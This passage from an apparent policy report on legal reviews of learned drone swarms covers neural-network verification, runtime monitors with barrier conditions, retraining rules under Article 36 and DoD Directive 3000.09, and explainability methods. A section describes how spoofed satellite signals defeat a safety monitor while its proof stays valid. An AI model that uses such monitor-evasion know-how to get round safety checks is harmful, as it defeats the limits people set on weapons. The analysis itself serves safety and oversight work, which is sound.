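Other rules were harder to prove. One took more than four days of computing for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on another four. The verifier also found a case where one network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another rule failed on 35 networks, but the engineers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so a counterexample can mean that the rule is wrong rather than the network.

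Verifiers have improved greatly since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The best tool also answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But it answered only 63 per cent of the questions about a set of image classifiers chosen partly because earlier attempts had run out of time.

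Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. A reviewer should therefore ask for results from two independent verifiers. Building another verifier need not take much work. The runner-up gave no wrong answers, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

Whether a single decision can be verified now depends more on what the engineers want to prove than on the size of the network. The questions about the large classifier concerned small changes to particular photographs. A rule such as "the network never attacks a bus" can't be checked the same way, because nobody can write down the range of pixel values that covers every picture of a bus. Some of the competition's problems use a second network to generate pictures, and the verifier checks everything that network can generate. Such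 a proof wouldn't cover a picture of a bus that the second network can't generate.

### Whole missions and several drones

A verifier might prove that no drone triggers its warhead when its position input is outside the box. Such a proof covers each decision separately but doesn't establish where the drones will be ten minutes later, because every action changes the next input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call single-decision checks the most mature kind but warn that a policy can pass at every step and still fail as small errors accumulate.

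To verify a whole mission, engineers need a mathematical model of the drones and their surroundings. The verifier repeatedly passes a range of starting positions through the network and the model, and its bounds usually loosen with each pass. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit of this kind of analysis at networks with hundreds of neurons.

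For networks with memory, the limit can be lower still. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) tested policies with tens of neurons on tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They proved that one policy with two layers of 16 neurons would keep the pole up indefinitely. For a policy with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four checks did not finish within the 10,000-second time limit.

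The verifier checked at most nine steps ahead in this task. It could still prove that a property holds for all future time when it found an invariant, a set of states that the system can't leave once inside. The example swarm's mission has 18,000 steps, so without an invariant the verifier would have to check far more steps than it did in these experiments.

Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when checking each agent separately is enough to make the team safe. For the example swarm, the answer depends on the rule. If no drone ever releases a weapon outside the box, the swarm doesn't either. But even if every drone is proven to attack only armoured vehicles, four of them could still dive on the same tank beside a house.

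In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied a learned policy for five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages on a 20-by-20 grid. They recorded 100,000 actions from the policy's networks and fitted a decision tree for each drone. They then translated the trees into a model for a program that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. Of the 18 properties they checked, 16 held. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent, and simulations of the original networks gave similar results.

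This is probably the closest published work to verifying the example swarm, but it is weaker than a proof about the networks. The trees matched the networks' actions 97.9 per cent of the time. At that rate, a drone that takes 18,000 actions in a mission would depart from its tree about 380 times. Farooq and Iqbal also estimated the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded runs, and they do not claim their model is formally conservative. They put the resulting worst-case error at 1.68 percentage points for seven drones and say the total stays well below 1 per cent, which can't be right because this error alone is larger.

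The method also becomes less useful as the swarm grows, because it adds up the collision probabilities of all pairs of drones. If each pair has a 0.03 per cent chance of colliding, the total for ten drones (45 pairs) is 1.35 per cent, which is already over the limit. For twenty drones (190 pairs), the total is 5.7 per cent, even if the true probability of a collision is much lower.

### Proofs for any number of drones

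A proof for twenty drones may not hold once only eleven are left. Parameterised verification avoids this problem by proving a property for any number of agents. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of a rule that two agents must never be in a restricted area together.

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio verified a property for any number of robots by checking a model of two, which took under a tenth of a second. An ordinary verifier couldn't finish building its model of 90 robots within an hour. Their method worked because the system, unlike some others, had a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more can't change the answer.

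Another technique, counter abstraction, tracks how many agents are in each state but not which ones. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites Kouvaros and Lomuscio's use of it for robot swarms, and later work by Lomuscio and Pirovano on swarms whose members act partly at random. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also developed a way to calculate the ratio of faulty to working robots in a swarm of unknown size, according to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). A reviewer could use a result like that to decide how many losses an approval should allow.

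Parameterised verification generally assumes identical agents that each follow a short list of states and rules. The example swarm's drones are identical, but their network has no such list. The method is therefore more useful for hand-written components around the network, such as a permit system that stops two drones from attacking the same vehicle.

Suppose a drone needs a permit to attack a vehicle, and issues itself one if it has heard from no other drone for five seconds. A model with two drones is enough to reveal the flaw, which is that both drones issue themselves a permit for the same vehicle if the radio link fails.

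A better design issues one permit before launch for each of the sixteen 1 km squares in the box. A drone may attack only in a square whose permit it holds, and it gives up the permit before sending it to another drone. A lost message can then destroy a permit but never duplicate it, however many drones there are. The design could still allow a double attack if a vehicle crosses into the next square during a dive, and a proof would miss this if the model left out moving vehicles.

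### Components that override the network

Engineers can also enforce a limit without proving anything about the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller normally flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks for imminent violations of the limit. If the monitor detects one, a switch hands control to a backup whose behaviour engineers have verified. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup simply rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

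In the example swarm, the backup could lock the warhead and turn the drone towards the centre of the box. The monitor needs a rule for when to step in, and a barrier condition provides one. Let h be the drone's distance inside the edge, in metres. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which that distance changes and α is a positive constant. A drone may fly towards the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If α is 0.2 per second, it may approach at 20 metres per second when it is 100 metres inside, at 10 when it is 50 metres inside, and not at all when it reaches the edge. A drone that starts inside and always meets the condition can never cross.

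The drone must also be able to brake as hard as this rule requires. At 20 metres per second, it has to slow by 4 metres per second every second. A drone that can slow by only 3 metres per second every second needs a smaller α, so that it starts braking further from the edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the general theory, including how to allow for such limits.

A drone that stays inside the box can still cause damage outside it if its warhead detonates near the edge. If the warhead damages everything within 10 metres, a second check has to block the trigger whenever the drone is less than 10 metres from the edge.

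The main advantage of this approach is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the network. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used a barrier to protect a small electricity grid, which stayed safe even when they attacked its neural controller. Likewise, an enemy who learned to confuse the example swarm's network couldn't lure a drone out of the box that way, provided the monitor worked.

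Even the backup controller doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. It uses no information about either controller's internals, so it would also work if a foreign seller withheld the weights.

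Overrides have drawbacks, however. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters based on barrier conditions can require a lot of computation in flight and can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. If a drone's network keeps steering towards a tank just outside the box, the filter could spend minutes repeatedly pulling the drone back.

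### False positions and conflicting overrides

The barrier condition applies to the position the drone measures, which may be wrong. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite signals that shift the measured position 300 metres towards the box, a drone 200 metres outside the box appears to be 100 metres inside. The monitor then leaves the trigger unlocked and lets the drone fly further out. The proof is still mathematically correct because it covers only the measured position.

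Inertial sensors provide a partial check because they track the drone's movement without outside signals, but their errors grow with time. If the position estimate drifts by half a metre per second, it could be off by 300 metres after ten minutes, and the sensors could no longer reliably detect the false shift. To be safe, the monitor would have to subtract the possible error from h. By the end of the mission, the possible error would reach 900 metres, leaving only about 5 of the box's 16 square kilometres usable.

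Comparing the drones' positions with each other would reveal a false signal that affects one drone, but not a signal that shifts all twenty equally. Once a drone's position sources disagree, it should lock its warhead. It may also have to land where it is, since it can't return home without knowing its position.

Two correct overrides can also conflict. Suppose drone 7 is close to the western edge when drone 12 approaches from the east. The edge rule requires drone 7 to move east, but the collision rule requires it to move west. If it can't climb or descend, no action satisfies both. Each rule may have its own proof, but each proof assumes that the drone can follow the rule.

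Overrides can also leave drones waiting for one another indefinitely. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses barriers to keep many agents apart, but leaves obstacles out of its tests of larger groups because obstacles can cause such deadlocks. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) trains controllers and their safety certificates together, which could help, but leaves delays, disturbances and real hardware to future work, and a jammed swarm in a strong wind would face all three.

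Legal limits are easier to enforce on firing than on flight paths. A drone can always hold fire, and doing so never requires another drone to fire, so any number of rules that only block firing can apply at once without conflict. Engineers should therefore give the weapon lock priority over everything else. Flight rules still matter because colliding drones can drop explosives on people below.

### Which legal requirements a component can enforce

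A component can enforce a requirement reliably if it can measure the relevant facts and engineers can write the rule down exactly. This is true of many of the conditions that a reviewer might attach to an approval, but not of the most important rules about targets:

| Requirement | What the component would use | Can it enforce the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the approved area | Position | Yes, within the position error |
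| Stop after thirty minutes | A clock | Yes |
| Limit the number of releases | Permits issued before launch | Yes |
| Return when contact is lost | Time since the last genuine message | Yes, if the drone knows its position |
| Attack only armoured vehicles | A label from a recognition system | Only when the label is right |
| Spare civilian vehicles and surrendering crews | Recognition and context | No |
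| Avoid excessive civilian harm | A judgement about harm and military advantage | No |

Limiting the number of weapon releases is harder for a swarm than for a single drone. If the drones share a running count and a hill blocks the radio link between two halves of the swarm, each half could use up the full allowance. If the limit is six, for example, one solution is to give six drones a permit for one release each before launch and let the others only search. The limit then holds without any communication, though a drone with no permit may find a tank and have to leave it alone.

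Having the drones return when they lose contact has a different drawback, because an enemy can end the mission by jamming them. The operator's messages also need to be hard to forge, or the enemy could keep the drones attacking after the operator has lost control.

The limit on target class can be only partly enforced. A separate component can block every attack on an object that isn't labelled an armoured vehicle, but the label probably comes from another neural network. If that network labels a tractor as a tank, the component will correctly apply its rule and allow the attack. The directive's clause on stopping or asking the operator has the same weakness when it depends on what the drones recognise. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends enforcement during operation where full verification isn't achievable, and lists uncertain perception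 among the reasons other safeguards leave gaps.

Proportionality is even harder to prove or enforce, because nobody has an exact formula for it. It also depends on facts that the drones don't have, such as whether a tank is about to attack or has been abandoned.

Reviewers can sometimes replace such a judgement with a stricter rule that a component can enforce. For example, the component could block all releases within 300 metres of any mapped building. This would prevent some lawful attacks, such as one on a tank beside an empty barn. It would also allow some unlawful ones, such as an attack on a lone tank on an open road as a crowded bus passes it.

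### Whether enforced limits make opacity harmless

When components enforce limits on the area, the time and the number of releases, the reasons for the network's behavior don't matter legally if every attack those limits allow would be lawful. For example, if the permitted area is closed ground where the only people and vehicles belong to the enemy's tank force, and nobody there is surrendering or wounded, even a very strange choice of target would probably be acceptable.

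Most places aren't like that. Suppose the box contains six tanks and four civilian lorries, and six drones have permits to attack. The drones could destroy all four lorries while staying within the box, the half-hour limit and their permits. How likely this is depends on the network, so the reviewer would still need evidence from trials and simulation.

Tighter limits reduce the harm, but they also make the weapon less useful. At the earlier error rate of one attack in ten near farms, cutting permits from six to two reduces the average number of mistakes per mission from 0.6 to 0.2, but the swarm also destroys far fewer tanks. The proportion of attacks that go wrong stays the same. If a drone hits a lorry, the monitor's records can show that it stayed within every limit, but not why it attacked the lorry.

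Adding a monitor can also change how the rest of the swarm behaves. If the network trained without one, each override may put a drone in a situation it rarely met in training, and the other drones will respond to its new position. Testers should therefore repeat their trials and searches with the monitor switched on. Otherwise they might miss, for example, that drones turned back at the edge tend to gather in one corner of the box, where several could attack the same vehicle without breaking any enforced limit.

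## When a retrained or altered swarm needs a new review

If testers find that drones turned back at the edge of the box gather in one corner, engineers will probably retrain the network to stop it. Reviewers then have a version that has never flown. Retraining might take a weekend, but at three live missions a day, it takes about a hundred days without a failure to show that the swarm fails on less than 1 per cent of missions. If engineers replace the network every month, each version flies 90 missions, and a clean record shows only that it fails on less than about 3.3 per cent of them. If they replace it every week, each version flies 21 missions, and the limit rises to about 13 per cent.

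Wood and Hamilton say this mismatch is sharpest for machine learning, where testing can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version. They also see strong reasons to keep updating a fielded model, since it benefits from retraining on current data from the war zone. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* points out that AI systems need changes over time to stay safe as well as effective, so leaving a network alone is not always safer.

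A small change in training can alter behaviour a lot. If an engineer cuts the example reward's penalty for a mistaken strike from 500 to 200, an attack has a positive expected score whenever the object is more than 67 per cent likely to be an armoured vehicle, down from 83 per cent. The effects of changing the training data are harder to trace. If engineers retrain the network only on snowy scenes to prepare for winter, it may get worse at recognising tractors in summer fields, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After retraining, nearly every weight may be slightly different, and nobody can tell from those differences how the network will behave.

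A swarm's behavior can also change after approval without retraining between missions. The swarm might learn during a mission, fly with different numbers or types of drones, or face an enemy with new tactics.

### Retraining between missions

Article 36 covers "new" weapons but doesn't define how much an old one must change to become new. States known to conduct reviews generally also review weapons whose modified behaviour could matter legally. The ICRC's guide is broader and covers any weapon modified after passing a review, while Buchan would require a new review only after a material change.

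A retrained swarm is best treated as a modified weapon. Whether the change is material should depend on how the swarm now behaves rather than on how many weights changed, since a million tiny adjustments might leave every action the same. A swarm that now fires at 67 per cent confidence instead of 83 needs new legal analysis, but one that only approaches tanks from a different side probably doesn't.

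Directive 3000.09 makes the military departments responsible for legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of these weapons. This clause isn't limited to substantial modifications, although it refers to other directives for how to conduct the reviews. It would be safest for a lawyer to see the test results for every retrained version, even if most need only a short note.

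The reviewers also have to know that a new version exists. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't define "materially", so a contract for the example swarm should require notice of every change to the weights, reward or simulator.

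### What counts as a substantial change

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, still the latest available version, has a separate rule for when a modified autonomous weapon must go back to senior officials. It lists five things that may have changed:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operational environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

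A modified weapon needs both rounds of senior review again if any of these "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon in a way that puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval.

The directive doesn't define "algorithms" or "substantially", but its requirement for rapid reprogramming refers to "autonomy algorithms". For a learned policy, reprogramming means retraining, so the trained network must be at least part of the algorithm. This counts against a developer who argues that the algorithm is only the code that trains and runs the network, and that retraining changes only the numbers inside the network. On that reading, a retrained network that behaved completely differently would still have the same algorithm.

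The wording of the original approval may matter even more. An approval of one particular network arguably excludes any retrained version, while an approval of "a learned policy for attacking armoured vehicles in open country" covers almost all of them.

It is also unclear who makes this judgement. A military department can ask the directive's working group whether a weapon needs senior approval, but doesn't have to. The directive has a rule on documenting exemptions, but no similar rule for a programme that considers a change too small to need that approval. A developer with a deadline could therefore decide that a retrained network is not substantially different and leave little record of why.

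The rule can conflict with the demand for rapid reprogramming. Suppose the example swarm, already in service, starts hitting burning vehicles as their crews climb out. Engineers retrain the network in a week, the kind of rapid change the directive calls for. If the new network differs substantially from the old one, senior officials must approve it twice before the commander can use it. Until then, the faulty version is the only approved one.

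Being able to change a weapon quickly does not give permission to use the changed weapon, so there is no formal contradiction. The commander can ground the swarm. Engineers may also be able to correct the behaviour outside the network, for example with a component that blocks any attack within 50 metres of a recent explosion for ten minutes. They could check that rule much faster than a retrained network, though it would also block attacks on an undamaged tank parked beside the burning one.

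In the longer term, the officials could approve a range of future changes in advance. For the example swarm, they could allow retraining on new terrain and weather if the reward, target class, number of drones and enforced limits stay the same, and if each version passes fixed tests. They would still review any new reward or target class. But they would be approving networks that nobody has trained yet, so they would rely almost entirely on the tests.

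The waiver for urgent military need also covers the rule on substantial changes. Congress has enacted a provision on notification of such waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Weakening the testing itself would also reduce the delay. A week after the presidential memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how he would reduce the risks if a revised directive compressed testing or accelerated fielding.

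The current directive requires testing even for changes that need no senior review. Any change made after initial operational tests must be checked to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. The directive doesn't list these features. If the developer counts only the geofence, the clock and the weapon lock, retraining the network can't degrade them, because they are outside it. The swarm would then pass even if it could no longer tell a tractor from a tank. Testers should count such learned abilities as critical safety features too.

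### More drones or different ones

Suppose a commander wants to launch forty drones instead of twenty, all running the approved network with its weights unchanged. The number of pairs that can interact rises from 190 to 780, and the area per drone falls to 0.4 square kilometres. If the whole swarm counts as the weapon under Article 36, doubling its size modifies the weapon. A new legal review is necessary if the larger swarm might cause different harm, for example because more drones converge on a single vehicle.

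The American rule is easier to avoid, because the number of drones isn't among the directive's five items. A developer who enlarges a swarm could truthfully say that the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures are the same. The testing requirement would still apply, because it covers any change to the system, but the senior officials might never hear about the larger swarm. They can prevent this by including the permitted number of drones in their original approval.

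A swarm that falls from twenty drones to sixteen in combat has not become a new weapon, because the first review should already have covered such losses.

Changing the mix of drones can require a new review even when the total stays at twenty. If five carry a warhead with twice the damage radius, each of those explosions affects four times the area, and lawyers would have to review both the warhead and the mixed swarm. A swarm that mixes two versions of the network is also a modified weapon, even if reviewers approved each version separately, because networks from different training runs can coordinate in incompatible ways. Engineers can prevent accidental mixing by checking before launch that the network weights on every drone have the same digital fingerprint.

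### New enemy tactics

A change in enemy tactics does not make the weapon new or modified under Article 36, but the facts behind its approval may no longer be true. At the earlier error rates for open country and farms, about one attack in 145 goes wrong if 2 per cent of attacks take place near farm machinery. If enemy crews start parking among tractors and that share rises to 30 per cent, about one attack in 30 goes wrong.

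The state can't ignore this merely because the article doesn't require another review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* derives a responsibility to assess new weapons from general commitments, such as not using unlawful ones. The same commitments support reassessing an old weapon when the evidence for its lawfulness no longer holds. Commanders must also take precautions in each attack, whatever the review concluded.

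The directive lists expected countermeasures among the changes that can require a new senior review, but the rule applies only to modified versions of a weapon. Read literally, it doesn't cover an unchanged swarm that meets a new tactic. Another clause requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more tests. For the example swarm, analysts could track how often its cameras record a tractor within 50 metres of a target. A jump from 2 to 30 per cent would be a reason to suspend missions and run new tests, even if no drone had hit a tractor. Engineers would then probably retrain the network, which would make the swarm a modified weapon and bring it under the review rule.

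A new enemy tactic can also change which American rules apply. The enemy might learn to scatter its tanks whenever drones approach. If a commander then launches the single-column version expecting it to hunt for the tanks one by one, the commander intends an autonomous use, which the exemption from senior review doesn't cover. Just Security adds that if such a hunt violated the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

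### Learning during a mission

The example swarm's weights are frozen. If engineers let the drones adjust their own weights in flight, they would create a materially different weapon, even if the starting weights were the same. Lawyers would have to review the ability to learn as well as the initial behaviour. Adding a learning algorithm to the frozen network would also very likely make the system substantially different under the directive.

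Reviewers could permanently approve a swarm that keeps learning after deployment only if they could foresee what the drones might encounter, what they would learn from it, and whether every resulting behaviour would be lawful. That is probably impossible unless the learning is very tightly constrained. Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment. A state would first certify the weapon for a limited set of situations, then monitor what it learns and review it again at intervals.

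Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, so the review has to happen before the weapon is used. If lawyers examine learned behaviour only after a month of fighting, the swarm may have spent most of that month attacking in ways nobody had reviewed. Repeated reviews can satisfy the article only if each one covers what the swarm does now and what it could reasonably learn to do before the next review.

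This limits how much the swarm may learn between reviews. Suppose the lawyers have assessed firing thresholds from 83 per cent down to 80, and the designers can guarantee that the threshold moves by at most one percentage point per mission. The next review must then take place before a fourth mission. A swarm whose threshold could drop to 60 per cent in one afternoon could not lawfully wait for a monthly review. Such a guarantee is hard to give because, although engineers can easily cap how far each weight moves, a tiny change in the weights may still reverse an action in some situations.

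The legal risk determines how much freedom a drone should have to learn. If it learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, it is pursuing the same goal more efficiently and needs no new review unless the change makes unlawful harm more likely. If it learns that attacks close to civilians succeed more often, the risk that the lawyers accepted has changed, so they must review it again. Better recognition of civilians is welcome, but the drone must not learn to loosen any restriction that reflects the law.

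This test is sensible, but it doesn't separate harmless improvements from dangerous ones as cleanly as it seems to. For example, a drone that aims ahead of a vehicle detonates its warhead where the vehicle is going, and someone may be standing there. Designers could let the drones adapt their flight paths but not how they recognize targets. In the example swarm, a single network handles both, so designers would first have to split it.

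If each drone in a swarm learns from its own experience, twenty networks that were identical before a mission will differ after it. Lawyers would have to assess every network and how they work together, possibly at a field base between missions. Researchers are working on systems that record their own changes and flag the need for a review. These could help with known risks, but they can only detect changes that their designers thought to measure.

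Cyber weapons also evolve, so they raise a similar timing problem. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses them as a guide to when a learning AI tool needs another review. A swarm that learns in flight can change much faster than lawyers can review it, so for now there is a strong case for collecting data in flight and retraining on the ground.

### Testing each new version

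Engineers have changed flight software often during a test programme without an accident. In April 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Pilots on board could switch the AI off but didn't need to during the dogfights.

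The programme is good evidence that software can be changed often and still be flight-tested carefully. But the X-62A was one aircraft, so the flights did not test coordination within a swarm, and it carried safety pilots, which small drones would not. The team was also testing the software, not releasing each version for combat. Lines of code are a poor measure of change in a learned policy, because retraining can alter every weight without changing any code.

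A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. As an illustration, testers of the example swarm could do the following after each retraining:

1. Run the approved and retrained networks through the same 10,000 simulated missions, with the same weather and vehicle routes.
2. Run the approved network again with every starting position shifted by 1 cm, to see how much the results vary without retraining.
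3. Replay every failure found in earlier versions, along with required cases such as ambulances and surrendering crews. The developers never see half of these cases.
4. Repeat the missions with jammed radios and with fifteen to nineteen drones.
5. Search for new failures with as much computing time as the approved network received.
6. Fly 59 live missions to look for common faults.

The first two steps might produce these results:

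| Network | Missions with a mistaken attack | Failures shared with the approved network's first run | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, shifted by 1 cm | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Retrained | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The approved and retrained networks both fail in 1 per cent of missions, so reporting only the average would show no change. But the retrained network fails in 80 missions that the approved one completed safely, far more than the 15 that small disturbances would explain. If 60 of the 80 involve farms at dusk, retraining has probably created a new weakness there. The lawyers should then treat the change as material, or exclude farms at dusk from the approval.

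Testers should always compare a retrained network with the last version that went through a full review. If they instead compare each network with its immediate predecessor and accept up to 10 per cent more failures each time, then after ten retrainings the swarm could fail about 2.6 times as often as the one the lawyers examined, even though every version passed.

This test would still miss any failure that depends on something absent from the simulator and too rare to appear in 59 flights. It could also miss a new group behavior that breaks no listed rule, such as two drones holding back until the crews emerge, unless someone watched the recordings or compared the flight patterns. The old failures are also a biased sample, because testers found them by searching for weaknesses in earlier networks, while an enemy would search for weaknesses in the new one. The live missions alone take about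 twenty days, so engineers who retrain a swarm every week could never finish testing one version before the next arrived.

### Advisers inside the companies

Wood and Hamilton propose starting the review much earlier. Governments would embed legal and operational advisers in defence firms to give advice, at each firm's discretion, while engineers develop the weapon. Review would continue throughout development instead of coming at the end.

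They argue that when a review begins only once a weapon is ready to deploy, officials are left far behind the technology, and any defect they find forces the company to redo every version built on it. If the example swarm's developers spent two weeks on each of eight versions before a lawyer questioned the reward, they might have to redo sixteen weeks of work. An on-site adviser could have asked about the 500-point penalty on the first day.

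Pump Court Chambers' *the lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate* makes a similar case, drawing on a practitioner's experience of weapons reaching military units with problems that would have been cheap to fix earlier. Its author now works on getting legal advice into design earlier and so has an interest in the idea. The article also points out that the duty under Article 36 falls on states, not companies. Even good advice to a company therefore can't replace the state's own decision.

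The main difficulty is the advisers' independence. Wood and Hamilton want them to help without adding oversight, so a company could choose not to ask them about an awkward change. An adviser who suggested a reward function would also be a poor judge of it later. A different lawyer should make the final decision, with direct access to the training records, including those for failed versions.

Giving the advisers inspection powers would not clearly be better, because engineers may speak more openly to someone who can't block their product. A concern raised in the second week could prevent more harm than a formal objection a year later. But this benefit depends on companies choosing to ask, so early advice is useful alongside an independent review and doesn't justify shortening it.

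Under the proposal, the government would also have to find specialists who understand both weapons and machine learning, a hundred of them if fifty companies each had one lawyer and one operational adviser. The Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That office doesn't conduct the legal reviews, so its vacancies don't measure the supply of weapons lawyers, but they make it doubtful that the Pentagon could quickly staff a much larger scheme. Moving the Pentagon's few experts into companies would also leave fewer to check the results.

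## Whether opacity is a reason to restrict learned swarms

Lawyers and testers can check every version of the example swarm's network without anyone being able to explain why a drone attacked one vehicle and ignored another. Some critics of autonomous weapons see this as a reason to ban such systems, or at least to confine them to places where a mistake would do little harm. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

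1. People may lawfully launch an attack only if they can anticipate its effects well enough to apply the law of war.
2. To do that, they need either an understanding of how the weapon makes its choices or tests that match the conditions of use.
3. Learned swarms provide neither.
4. States should therefore ban learned swarms or confine them.

The argument supports a ban on all use only if premise 3 is true in every environment. If testers know enough about the swarm to justify using it in a desert but not in a town, the argument supports only keeping it out of towns.

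### What a commander has to anticipate

The first premise is the least controversial. The *Rolling text* (2025) would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It is the December working draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), where diplomats have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon.

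That rule, like an Article 36 review, concerns the swarm's effects, including what the drones hit and where and how often they err, rather than why a particular drone went first.

Defenders of learned weapons often reply that people are opaque too. A commander who sends a platoon to clear a wood can't inspect the soldiers' brains, and the reasons soldiers give afterwards may be wrong. In an experiment the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position when the researchers asked why.

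The reply is right that the law has never required a full account of how an attacker reaches a decision. But commanders can predict soldiers in ways that don't carry over to a network. They can assume, without running 299 trials, that their soldiers know what a white flag means. They can also tell soldiers that a school bus uses the northern road and expect them to work out what follows. The example swarm learned only the behavior that its simulator rewarded, so if nobody simulated white flags, it probably won't respond to them.

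A related reply is that armed forces already accept weapons whose users don't know exactly what they will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) confirms that forces use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. However, they generally do so where civilians are absent or excluded, and often under human supervision. This precedent is therefore a better argument for confining learned swarms to similar conditions than for using them freely. The same paper lists the development of swarms among the trends that could erode existing limits.

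### What explanation methods reveal about a group

If engineers could explain a learned swarm, premise 3 would be false. The best-known early attempt to do this for groups is MAVIPER, which Milani, Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. It turns trained networks into decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions that end in an action.

MAVIPER extends VIPER, a method for single agents. The trained network plays a game while a program records each observation and action, and the program then fits a decision tree to these records. When the tree plays, its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached. The program adds what the network would have done there to the records and fits a better tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would hurt performance most.

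MAVIPER extends this to a group by growing all the agents' trees together. As it grows each tree, it uses the other agents' unfinished trees to predict what they will do. In three simple games, its agents coordinated better than agents whose trees had grown separately.

A decision tree with at most six yes-or-no questions on any path has no more than 64 outcomes, so a patient officer could read all of it. The tree explains the policy exactly if it controls the drones, because it is then the policy itself. If the network controls them instead, the tree is only an approximation, and its accuracy can be misleading.

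Farooq and Iqbal's trees, for example, matched their drones' actions 97.9 per cent of the time. The example swarm takes 360,000 actions in a mission. If it makes six attacks, each with a nine-second dive, the dives account for 540 of those actions, or 0.15 per cent. A tree could get all of them wrong and still match the network 99.85 per cent of the time. A reviewer should therefore check how well the tree matches the network's decisions to attack, especially the mistaken ones.

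Flying with the trees themselves avoids this problem, but a real drone would still need a neural network to interpret its camera images. Decision trees work best with a few meaningful inputs, such as the distance to a vehicle, and the network would have to find the vehicle in the image first. Even if the tree's rule were as clear as "attack if the object is a tank and no drone is closer", nobody would be able to explain why the network mistook a tractor for a tank.

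Even a perfect explanation of one drone does not explain the swarm. Drones that each follow a readable rule can still end up assigned to the same vehicle, as in the auction described in the first section, so twenty drones running the same readable decision tree would need group trials.

Other methods describe the group directly. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) presents a program that summarises which tasks a team completes, in what order, and which agents cooperate on them. The program also answers questions about the agents' behaviour in words. For the example swarm, a summary might show that four drones usually search the ridge first. If asked why drone 12 did not attack a tank at the crossroads, the program might answer that drones in its position attack only when no other drone is nearer.

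Those answers can contain only the features that someone chose to describe. If the cause was a long evening shadow and the program has no feature for shadows, it will give some other condition that happened to coincide with such shadows, so the answer may sound sensible but be wrong.

The 2022 method assumed central control, which makes a team's behaviour easier to summarise. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends it to agents that each act on their own information, as the example swarm's drones do. The order of such agents' tasks can differ from run to run, so a summary has to allow for several orders. The extended method is closer to what a swarm reviewer needs, but the researchers tested it on simulated tasks far simpler than a battlefield.

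### Whether explanations help people predict a swarm

Boggess and her colleagues also tested their explanations on people. In both studies, participants who received the explanations answered questions about the agents' behaviour significantly better. This is evidence against the view that nobody can understand a learned team.

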